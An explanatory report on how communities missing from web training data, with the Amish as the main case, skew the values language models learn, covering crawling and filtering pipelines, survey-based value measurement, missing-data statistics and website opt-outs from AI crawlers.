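# How missing communities in training data skew the values AI models learn

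## How web text shapes a model's values, and who is missing from it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a huge collection of documents, most of them from the web. The people who wrote those documents reveal, usually without meaning to, what they consider normal, right or acceptable. The model learns these patterns along with grammar and facts, and they affect how it answers questions about divorce or how strictly to bring up a child. People who write little online, or who keep their writing off the web, contribute little to these patterns.

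The Amish are one such community, a Christian denomination in North America whose members drive horse-drawn buggies and avoid the electrical grid. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, including children. They write a good deal. The Budget, a weekly newspaper in Sugarcreek, Ohio, prints around 70 pages of letters every Wednesday from some 1,200 correspondents, called "scribes", who report on crops, births, deaths and visits. It has 20,000 paid subscribers, and its publisher intends to keep it off the internet, according to WYSU's *This Ohio newspaper avoids the internet. Its readers like it that way* (2026). In 2006 the editors proposed putting it online, but they dropped the plan after the scribes threatened to strike because they feared their letters would become entertainment for outsiders, AP (2009) reported.

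Outsiders write a great deal about the Amish. Amish America's *How do readers choose Amish novels?* counts 85 new Amish novels in 2012. The best-known novelist, Beverly Lewis, has sold 13.5 million copies, and The Week's *The appeal of Amish romance novels* notes that neither Lewis nor the genre's other stars are Amish. Most of the genre's writers and readers are middle-aged white evangelical women, according to Canadian Mennonite's *Peeking under the bonnet*. The novels reach the web through blurbs, excerpts and readers' reviews. The scribes' words reach it mostly when a reporter quotes them. In *The last newspaper standing*, the reporter LeMay reproduces more than a dozen letters, including one about a pet frog that tried to eat a wasp, chosen for readers who are mostly not Amish.

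### From a person's view to a model's answer

A person's view passes through five steps before it reaches a model's answer: writing, crawling, filtering, pretraining and post-training. A community's views can be lost at any of these steps.

The person first has to put the view into writing somewhere that a machine can reach, and most scribes don't. Even if the 2006 plan had gone ahead, the letters would have carried only part of what their writers think is right. WYSU reports that The Budget's staff cut anything political or controversial, including debates over church rules.

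Next, a program called a crawler has to find the page by following links, then store a copy. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, runs a crawler and gives its archive away. Most open training corpora (the text collections models learn from) derive from that archive. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

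Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. It also cannot fetch everything, so it ranks addresses, partly by harmonic centrality. For a site x, this is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site that thousands of others link to scores high, and a site with no links to it scores zero. A small community's forum can therefore be online and open to crawlers but still absent from the archive. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that he wants the archive to represent the open web in language, community and culture (Skrenta, 2026). That is a worthwhile aim, but even a perfect sample of the open web would not include The Budget.

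Raw crawls are full of menus, spam and repetition, so developers filter them. Google built C4, one of the first widely used corpora of this type, from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, draws on 96 snapshots and comes to 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later corpus built on FineWeb, lists the main operations:

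1. Software extracts the text from each page.
2. A blocklist removes adult sites, a classifier keeps only pages that score at least 0.65 as English, and a set of rules throws out repetitive or low-quality text.
3. A matching algorithm removes near-duplicates within each snapshot.
4. Further rules, mostly from C4, remove more.

About 40% of documents passed the English test, and the other 60% became the starting point for a multilingual corpus, as *FineWeb2* (2025) explains. For an earlier English corpus, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the language test removed about half of all documents, and that quality filtering and deduplication each halved what was left, leaving roughly one document in eight.

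Quality filters depend on someone's definition of quality, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, identify them as a place where developers' own values enter the data. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, contains pages that a classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, scored as educational. Its stricter version keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filter would probably remove a letter about Sunday's supper and the dishes afterwards.

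Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, builds a model from the surviving text. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, it adjusts the model to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, so the model keeps the sum low by matching the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose 98 of every 100 documents that address a question give one answer and two give the other. If the context doesn't indicate which kind of document this is, a well-trained model will give the two answers probabilities near 0.98 and 0.02. As a result, the model may almost never give a small community's answer, even when that community's text is in the corpus.

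Post-training then uses much smaller and more deliberate collections. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for OLMo 3, whose developers publish its data. Pretraining uses 90% of its compute on broad web text and the last 10% on a smaller, more heavily filtered set. The model then learns from example dialogues in supervised fine-tuning, and from pairs of answers, one of which is treated as better, in preference optimisation. The main pretraining collection is 4.05 terabytes, against 3 gigabytes for the dialogues and 810 megabytes for the preferences. Size is a poor guide to influence, since the post-training sets come last and deal directly with how the model should answer.

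A community can be missing from post-training because none of its members write or rank the answers used to train the model. People who don't use computers are unlikely to take such work. Even the annotators have limited say, because project managers and clients often choose which values they apply, as Ziems and colleagues note.

### Text by a community, about it and in its language

Text written by a community's members, text about the community, and text in its language are different things, and a corpus can contain plenty of one and almost none of another.

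People can easily mistake coverage of a language for coverage of the community that speaks it. The Amish speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, among themselves but read and write mainly in English, according to Elizabethtown College's *Language* (2013). An English-only filter therefore does not explain why their writing is missing, and collecting more Pennsylvania Dutch text would add little of it. Germans in Europe with an interest in the dialect created the Pennsylvania Dutch Wikipedia, as the Max Kade Institute's *Pennsylvania Dutch Documentation Project* records. The older poems and plays in the language date from a time when most of its fluent speakers came from Lutheran and Reformed families. A model could learn good Pennsylvania Dutch from these texts and still be trained on hardly any Amish writing.

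Web pages seldom record who wrote them, so it is hard to tell from a corpus whether a group's members wrote the text about them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that when a text names an identity, an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it. A model asked to speak as a member may therefore give an outsider's impression. They tested this in 2023 on four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Members of each group answered for themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and the researchers checked which set the model's answers resembled more. For a question about what life is like with a given identity, they made 24 comparisons per group (six measures of similarity on each of four models). The models' answers were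 significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. The researchers also tested whether models judged phrases offensive as outsiders would, but only for race and gender, and found no such effect.

Those models are now old, and the study did not include the Amish. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders comment on more often than members do, and the Amish seem to fit that description as well as any group.

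Text by outsiders is still useful. The scholars at Elizabethtown College use correspondents' reports in The Budget for their population estimates, so some of what the correspondents know does reach the web. But it is presented there as information about the Amish. A model may be able to explain accurately why an Amish church restricts telephones, and still give that reasoning almost no weight when someone who has not mentioned the Amish asks whether a family should own a telephone.

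### What a model's values are, and how researchers measure them

From here on, "a model's values" means the answers it tends to favour on questions about what is right, acceptable or important. This definition doesn't require the model to believe anything, but it does require some consistency, which a single answer cannot establish. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, about the importance of religion and got different answers depending on whether the question said "how important" or "how unimportant". Careful studies therefore ask each question many times and in different versions. Ceron and colleagues tested a model on 239 policy statements, presenting each statement in 72 versions and each version 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

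Researchers mostly borrow their questions from surveys of people, which come with human answers for comparison. The World Values Survey has used a common questionnaire with national samples in over 90 countries since 1981, according to the European University Institute's *World Values Survey*. Together with its European sister survey, it interviewed more than 156,000 people between 2017 and 2022, as the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports, and a new wave began in 2024. Interviewers can ask the questions aloud, so people who have never posted online can still take part.

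*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) tests models on survey items such as "It is a duty towards society to have children", which is answered on a scale. For example, the researchers put the item to a model in Swahili, tell it to respond as a citizen of Kenya would, and average its answers over three runs. If the Kenyan average were 8 and the model's were 4, the error would be (8 − 4)/8, or 50%. This measures how well a model can imitate Kenyans on request. It doesn't measure what the model favours when nobody has specified a nationality, which is what "values" refers to in this report.

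OpinionQA measures both the opinions a model expresses by default and those it expresses when asked to imitate a group. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. One question is how important it is to the respondent to live "in a community where most people share your religious views", with four options from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers take the probability that the model gives to each option's letter, leave out refusals, and rescale the rest to sum to one. They can then compare this distribution with the human one.

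To compare the model's distribution of answers with the group's, they use the Wasserstein distance W. This is the smallest possible total of probability moved, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale, needed to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the alignment on a question is 1 − W/(N − 1), and the overall score is the average across questions. If everyone in a group answers "very important" on a four-option scale, a model that puts all its probability on "somewhat important" is one step off and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model that puts it all on "not at all important" scores 0. A measure that only checked for overlap would treat the two models as equally wrong.

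A high score on OpinionQA is not necessarily good. Santurkar and colleagues call it a probe and warn against optimising for it, because no model can match every group at once and some views are not worth matching. Whether a model's values are biased depends on which target population is chosen, meaning the people whose values the model is supposed to reflect.

Surveys also have gaps. Pew draws its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and offers households without internet a telephone interview or a tablet, so it reaches people whom a web crawler misses. But its samples are too small to describe a community like the Amish, who make up at most about one in 800 people in the United States. A poll of 4,000 people would include about five of them on average, assuming they accepted the tablet. Pew's list of religions has no entry for the Amish, so their answers would be counted under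 "Protestant" or "Other".

The Amish are missing from training data mainly because they live offline, and partly because the scribes refused when they had the chance to go online. Other communities are missing because websites block AI crawlers, individuals withhold what they have written, little text exists in their language, or a filter discards it. The reason for a community's absence affects how closely the people who remain in the data resemble those who are gone, and statisticians classify missing data on the same basis. A community's absence need not change what a model favours. If the Amish gave the same answers as the Americans who do write online, a model trained without them would favour the same answers. But the Amish would very probably answer differently about the importance of living among people of one's own faith. The rest of this report covers when absence changes what a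 model favours, and by how much.

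## What missing-data statistics says about absent communities

Survey researchers have long had to draw conclusions about people who never answered them. Much of their reasoning starts from *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the missing data. The answer depends on what affects a person's chance of being missing, and statisticians now distinguish three cases.

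Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every data point has the same chance of being missing. Suppose a disk fails and destroys one crawled page in twenty, regardless of content. The dataset is now smaller but holds the same mix of views.

Data are missing at random (MAR) when everyone within a group has the same chance of being missing, and the data record the groups. Despite the name, the gaps can be very lopsided. A filter that keeps 90% of English pages and 1% of Swahili pages still meets this definition if it treats all Swahili pages alike, whatever they say about divorce. The surviving Swahili pages are then typical of the lost ones, and an analyst who knows how many Swahili speakers there are can correct the imbalance.

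Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a view is missing depends on the view itself, even within the recorded groups. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of an opinion survey that people with weaker opinions answer less often. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) gives an example from the web, measuring how many websites refuse to let AI developers train on their content. Common Crawl's lists of sites are a convenient starting point, but they seldom include sites that refuse by blocking its crawler. Lawenda checked the Slovak list against 10,000 domains picked at random from the national registry. Of the reachable sites in the random sample, 4.30% refused, compared with 2.94% of those that were also on the list. An estimate based on the list would therefore be about a third too low.

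The Amish probably belong in this last class. Their churches restrict technology for religious reasons that also affect what members would say about family and community. If web pages recorded the writer's religion, the case would come closer to MAR, since an analyst could compare Amish writers with the Amish population. Even then, Amish people who post online are probably less strict than those who don't. Nobody could confirm this from the web pages alone, because the views of those who don't post are missing.

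People can also be present in the data but silent on a particular subject. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes item nonresponse, where someone skips a question, from unit nonresponse, where someone is missing from the survey entirely. The scribes of The Budget are missing entirely. If the newspaper went online, they would become item nonrespondents on anything controversial, because its editors cut that material.

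Missing data can do two kinds of damage. Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, studied machine-learning systems that request labels and often don't get them. They describe a "volume effect", where the system has fewer examples to learn from, and an "imbalance effect", where the remaining examples have a different mix. A developer with 15 trillion tokens of English can usually lose some volume without much harm, but adding more text of the same kind doesn't correct the imbalance.

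### How unequal participation turns into bias

Suppose a country has two communities. Community A makes up 90% of the people, and 70% of its members endorse a norm, such as allowing unhappy couples to divorce. Community B makes up the other 10%, and 20% of its members endorse it. National support is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%.

Now suppose that 50% of A and 5% of B write online, and that support within each community is the same among writers as among non-writers. Writers from A make up 45% of the country's population, and writers from B 0.5%. Support among all writers is (0.45 × 70% + 0.005 × 20%) / 0.455, or 69.5%. A corpus that counted each writer once would overstate support by 4.5 percentage points.

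A general formula gives the same result. Let yᵢ be 1 if person i endorses the norm and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be the probability that person i writes online. Averaging over the whole population, the expected share of people who write and endorse the norm is mean(πy), and the expected share who write at all is mean(π). In a large population, support among the writers is therefore very close to mean(πy) / mean(π). Subtracting the true level of support, mean(y), gives the bias:

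bias = [mean(πy) − mean(π) × mean(y)] / mean(π) = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The numerator is the covariance between participation and the view, which is positive when people who endorse the norm are more likely to write. In the example, mean(πy) is 0.316, mean(π) is 0.455 and mean(y) is 0.65, so the covariance is 0.316 − 0.455 × 0.65 = 0.02025. Dividing that by 0.455 gives 0.0445, or about 4.5 points.

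A low participation rate does not cause bias by itself. If only 1% of each community wrote online, the covariance would be zero and support among the writers would be the correct 65%. If participation in both communities fell to a tenth of its current level, support among the writers would stay at 69.5%, because A's members would still be ten times as likely to write as B's. Higher participation can make the bias slightly worse. If 90% of A wrote online and B stayed at 5%, the corpus would include 81.5% of the population instead of 45.5%, and support among the writers would rise to 69.7%.

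Most survey evidence suggests that response rates are a poor guide to bias. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examines 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and finds that bias did not rise as response rates fell. It cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva and an earlier one by Groves alone, both of which found that a survey's nonresponse rate was not a good indicator of its nonresponse bias. However, it also cites Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that bias tends to be larger where response rates are lower.

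That result offers limited reassurance about web text. Jabkowski and colleagues measured bias by the sex of the respondents, and a survey could get the balance of men and women right while missing most religious conservatives. They also studied only surveys that began with a random sample of the whole population. Web text doesn't begin with a random sample, and people choose whether to write. Jabkowski and colleagues point out that even in a good survey, the largest possible bias grows as more people fail to respond.

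The two-community example is a case of MAR if someone records which community each writer belongs to. An analyst could then measure the two communities' support in the corpus, 70% and 20%, weight these figures by the census proportions of 90 to 10, and recover the true 65%. But suppose that members of B who endorse the norm are more at ease online, so that 15% of them write, against 2.5% of B's other members. B's overall participation is still 5%, but 60% of its writers now endorse the norm. Support among all writers hardly changes, at 69.9%. The census correction now gives 69%, so most of the error remains.

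Language models complicate this because pretraining is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the model that makes the observed text most probable. Rubin showed that likelihood-based analyses can ignore the missing-data process if the data are missing at random and the process shares no parameters with the quantities of interest. So when the context shows that a writer belongs to B, a well-trained model can in principle learn B's 20% from the few members who write. When the context doesn't indicate the writer's community, the model averages over the writers in the corpus and gives 69.5%. The model's values, as the previous section defined them, are answers of this second kind.

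### Why a larger corpus does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the bias formula in a way that separates the quality of the data from their quantity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the view across the population. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the view. The identity follows from the earlier formula when each person is recorded as in the data (1) or out of it (0). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of being in the data is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The identity is exact and holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it.

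In the example, f is 0.455, so the middle term is 1.094. For a yes-or-no view that 65% of people hold, σ is √(0.65 × 0.35), or 0.477. An error of 0.0445 then implies a correlation of about 0.085, which most researchers would call weak.

Comparing the corpus with a random sample shows how much damage this does. The typical squared error of a random sample of n people is about σ²/n, which equals the squared error of the corpus when n = 0.2275 / 0.0445², or about 115. For estimating support for the norm, data from everyone who writes online is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 115 people. That figure is the same for a country of a million people, with 455,000 writers, and a country of 100 million, with 45.5 million writers. An analyst who mistook the 455,000 writers for a random sample would report 69.5% support with a margin of error of roughly a tenth of a point, when the actual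 error is about 4.5 points.

The same arithmetic, applied to Lawenda's Slovak figures, gives a similar result for a real web dataset. The Common Crawl list contains some 117,000 Slovak domains, but using it to estimate how many of the country's sites refuse AI training is only as accurate as using a random sample of about 220.

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The correlation is larger than it looks, because its possible range is narrow when few people are in the data. When 1% of a population responds and opinion is evenly split, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1 even if everyone who responds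 is on the same side. Correlations from datasets that cover different shares of a population are therefore hard to compare. If participation in both A and B fell to a tenth of its original level, the correlation would drop from 0.085 to 0.02 while the error stayed the same.

No one can calculate the correlation from the corpus alone, because the corpus has no data on the people missing from it. Calculating it requires an outside source of truth, such as an election result. For values, the nearest equivalent is a survey with a good random sample, like the World Values Survey.

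Official vaccination records gave researchers an outside check of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared the records with two very large surveys of American adults. One invited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, received about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. A week's 250,000 Facebook responses estimated that share about as accurately as a random sample of 10 people would have. A much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos was more accurate than either large survey.

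Reinhart and Tibshirani, who help run the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but object to judging it by that estimate alone. They had designed it to detect changes and compare places, which it can do as long as its bias stays fairly constant. On 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date for comparing states, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. By the summer, it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

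This is a fair objection, and it applies to text as well. A corpus that overstates support for divorce everywhere may still show correctly that one region supports it more than another. But a model's default answer depends on the overall level of support in its training text, so it can still be skewed when the regions are ranked correctly. Reinhart and Tibshirani also note that the identity has no term for measurement error and assumes that people report their views accurately. That assumption is a further problem for web text, because people online joke, exaggerate, and repeat things they don't believe.

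### Communities with no chance of being included

Survey researchers distinguish nonresponse bias, which comes from people who could have answered but didn't, from coverage error, which comes from people the survey could never have reached. The Facebook survey had both problems, because it sampled only adults who had used Facebook in the previous month and some of the users it invited didn't answer. Its operators adjusted for each problem separately, as *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023) describes.

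Someone who reads web forums but rarely posts resembles a survey nonrespondent, while an Amish household without a computer isn't covered at all. Lawenda also counts sites that block Common Crawl's crawler as coverage error.

If B's participation fell from 5% to zero, average support among the writers would barely change, rising from 69.5% to 70%. But the corpus would lose all its direct evidence about B, and the average could no longer be corrected by giving B's writers more weight, because B would have no writers.

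The economist Charles Manski developed a way to put bounds on the true figure even then. Suppose that B is wholly absent and that A's writers are typical of A. Supporters of the norm in A make up 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the country. National support is therefore 63% if nobody in B endorses the norm, and 73% if everyone in B does, since B is 10% of the country. The true figure must lie between these bounds, and in the example it is 65%.

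The gap between the bounds equals B's share of the population, so no amount of extra text from A can narrow it, but evidence about B can. If a small survey showed that support in B was between 10% and 40%, the national figure would have to be between 64% and 67%.

These bounds also depend heavily on the assumption that the members of A who write online are typical of A, which is often the weakest part of the argument. Without that assumption, the views of the half of A that doesn't write online are as unknown as B's. Known supporters are then 31.5% of the population and people whose views are unknown are 55%, so the bounds run from 31.5% to 86.5%.

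Some researchers already apply this method to language models, which often fail to give a scorable answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measures how much models' stated ideology differs when the user's biography is liberal rather than conservative. To check the results, it assigns the missing answers in the most unfavourable way. For Claude Haiku 5.5, this gave a range of −0.045 to 1.146 for the shift, so even its direction was uncertain in the worst case.

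The bounds are very tight for a community as small as the Amish. The Amish are at most about one in 800 Americans, so leaving them out completely can shift an estimate of average American opinion by no more than an eighth of a percentage point. Many small absences can add up, particularly if the missing communities share a view, as several strict religious groups might on divorce. But the absence of the Amish alone hardly affects how well a model matches the American average, so the reason to worry about it must be a different goal, such as giving good answers to Amish people or to people asking about them.

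### Where the survey analogy breaks down

So far each writer has counted once, as in a survey, but in a training corpus writers count in proportion to the tokens they produce. Suppose participation stays at 50% and 5%, and people who endorse the norm write twice as much as people who don't. Support measured by tokens would then be 82%. The unequal participation of A and B added 4.5 points to the true figure of 65%, and the difference in how much people write adds another 12.5. Because of this difference, a corpus could include every community and still badly misrepresent support for the norm.

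Differences in how much people write can be much larger than that. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a census of several training corpora, puts the median book at 77,297 tokens. The median document in each web corpus it covers is less than a hundredth as long. A single book can therefore contribute more text than a hundred people who each wrote one ordinary page. Duplicates add to the imbalance. Ziems and colleagues report that in corpora that combine many sources, over half of the documents have at least one duplicate. Developers remove many of these, but a widely quoted article can still appear in many slightly different forms.

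Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people speak a language. The multilingual corpus mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to Ziems and colleagues. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but its text in the corpus would fit into eight books of median length.

Filtering by page can also remove some people more often than others. *TED-On* (2019) is one framework that adapts total survey error, the survey profession's checklist of possible errors, to posts and other traces of online behaviour. It includes "user selection error", which can arise when researchers discard posts and thereby lose the people who wrote them. Suppose a filter keeps one document in eight, roughly the share the RefinedWeb pipeline kept, and picks them purely at random. Someone who wrote a single page has a 12.5% chance of remaining in the corpus, while someone who wrote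 twenty has a 93% chance. On average, the balance of views by token stays the same, but most people who rarely write disappear, so people are not missing completely at random even though pages are.

Counting the writers who identify themselves as members of a community is an unreliable way to check for this. *TED-On* warns that such selections often add coverage error of their own, because people who label themselves may differ from those who don't. For example, we could learn little about Amish people in general from a count of self-described Amish bloggers.

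Survey respondents also speak mainly for themselves, whereas much of the web is people writing about each other. Suppose a journalist from A writes that most people in B disapprove of divorce. Meng's identity requires each entry in the data to be one person's view, and it is unclear whose view this sentence represents. Like outsiders' writing about the Amish, it may inform the model about B without changing the model's default answers, and the formula has no term to distinguish these two effects.

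The bias formula still helps identify which absences could matter and roughly how much, though it works best for estimating the direction of the error. To predict the size of the error in a corpus, an analyst would need to know how much each group writes, how often others copy that writing and what the filters remove. Developers seldom publish this information by community. Even with it, the prediction would apply only to the text, and later training could still change the model's answers.

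### Whose views should the model reflect?

These calculations all assume a target population, and there is no agreed one for language models. The choice can matter more than any of the quantities above. The table applies several targets to the same corpus, in which support for the norm is 69.5%, again counting each writer once.

| Target population | True support | Error of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
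| Everyone in A and B | 65% | +4.5 points |
| The model's users, if 60% of A and 10% of B use it | 69.1% | +0.4 points |
| One country, if only A lives there | 70% | −0.5 points |
| One country, if only B lives there | 20% | +49.5 points |

Taking the world's population as the target gives each person equal weight. People in India and China would get more than a third of the weight, and much of the total would go to people who have never written anything online. A model that matched this target would often disagree with majorities in the country where its developers work. It would also do little for small communities, since the Amish are about one in 20,000 people worldwide. Weighting communities equally would help small ones, and would put the target in the example at 45%. But someone would have to decide what counts as a community, and a person in a small community would get far more weight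 than a person in a large one.

A single country is an easier target to measure because it usually has a census and good national surveys. Choosing one country as the target also fits the idea that a model should respect the norms of the place where people use it. However, a national average can hide a minority within the country, just as a global average can, and a model with users in 100 countries would need 100 sets of values or some way to choose between them.

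Developers might prefer to match their users, since they know the most about them and users are the ones who read the answers. But a community that doesn't write online is likely to use language models less too. In the table, choosing users as the target removes nearly all of the error without adding any text from B. The choice can also reinforce itself, since people in B who find the model's answers alien have less reason to start using it. Models also affect people who don't use them, such as an Amish family whose social worker asks one for advice.

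Some people would reject all of these targets and want a model to give the ethically best answers instead. On this view, a model that accurately reflects a majority's support for a cruel norm has bad values. Missing-data statistics can't estimate an ethical ideal, because an ideal isn't the average of anyone's views. Absence can still do harm, since a missing community may have noticed a consideration that everyone else has overlooked. The number of people missing is a poor measure of that loss, because one letter from a scribe explaining why her church restricts telephones might supply a reason that another million posts by people with telephones would not.

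## Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Refusal is the easiest kind of absence from training data to count, because website owners publish it. Anyone can download a newspaper's robots.txt file and see which AI companies the publisher has refused, whereas a family without a computer leaves no such record. Researchers have collected millions of robots.txt files and found that the sites that refuse differ from those that don't.

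### How a website refuses

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, trace robots.txt back to 1994, when crawlers were multiplying and owners wanted to keep the disruptive ones out. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and consists of groups of rules. Each group starts with the name of a crawler and then lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. A newspaper that wanted to stay in search engines but keep its articles from OpenAI and Common Crawl might publish this:

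```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, and the slash stands for the whole site. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. If a group of rules names a crawler, that crawler follows those rules and ignores the general group. If two rules in a group conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer matching path, so an owner can block a whole site except for one folder. If there is no file, crawlers may fetch everything.

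Refusing crawlers by name works badly for an owner who wants to refuse all AI training, because the owner has to know every crawler's name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues listed 63 AI crawlers and related services, and the most restrictive news sites they found refused 54 of them. Few owners refuse that many. Among Slovak sites that refuse crawlers by name, 42% name only those of a single company, according to Lawenda.

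The file also governs only what a crawler fetches, and an owner may care more about how the page is used afterwards. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, introduced Content Signals to let owners state preferences about that use. An owner adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, which lets search engines use the page but refuses its use in training. If the line omits a use, the owner has expressed no preference about it.

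Blocking CCBot keeps a site out of Common Crawl's archive, and therefore out of every corpus that developers derive from it. If the owner only adds the Content Signal, the site stays in the archive, and each developer who downloads the archive has to look up the signal and decide whether to respect it.

Neither method can force anyone to comply, but website owners can also set their servers to turn away visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. Researchers call this active blocking. A crawler that gives a false name may still get through.

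### One opt-out for four companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a shared signal that websites can use to opt out of AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it the same day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts `__usage_ai-training` where the name of a crawler would normally go (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Kelley's example opts a whole site out of training except for the folder with its press kit.

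The companies have different timetables:

- Microsoft will begin honouring the new preferences on 1 February 2027, as it crawls each page. Sites that now refuse through its older NoArchive and NoCache tags have until 1 March to switch if they want to keep their restrictions, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*.
- Google aims to support the signal in 2027. In the post that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes, it plans to treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. Google's documentation is a little more precise and gives "early 2027", as Rijo notes.
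- OpenAI aims to implement it "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.
- Anthropic has started work on it, Kelley told an IETF mailing list, but he gave no date.

Older refusals don't automatically count as the new opt-out signal. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a general rule with an asterisk never does, so an owner who has closed a site to all crawlers will still have expressed no preference about training. At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of the Gemini answers that cite web pages, but it won't affect rankings in ordinary search.

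In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, cautions that the proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and people submit over 1,000 a year. But Cooper thinks the signal could become the standard in practice because the four companies are so large. The proposal takes its definition of AI training from *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group is still discussing.

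If it does, it could change who refuses. Keeping a list of 50 crawlers up to date takes staff, and adding two lines to a file doesn't, so small sites may start to refuse as often as large ones. More text would then be missing, but the imbalance between large and small sites could shrink. As the example of the two communities showed, a drop in participation doesn't harm the balance of views if it is proportionally the same everywhere.

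### Which websites refuse

Large and popular sites refuse AI crawlers most often. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the sites behind three training corpora. According to Lawenda's summary, it found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text and on 3.4% of a random sample of the other sites.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites in late summer 2025. Of these, 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. More than 14% of sites about news and politics blocked GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites.

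The study then used two datasets to look for political differences. The first was 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, had scored for political leaning and accuracy. The second was about 15,200 web domains that earlier researchers had placed on a scale according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared links to them on Twitter.

| Websites | Share that block GPTBot |
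|---|---|
| News outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Domains with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Domains shared mostly by Democrats | 7.3% |
| Domains shared mostly by Republicans | 7.0% |

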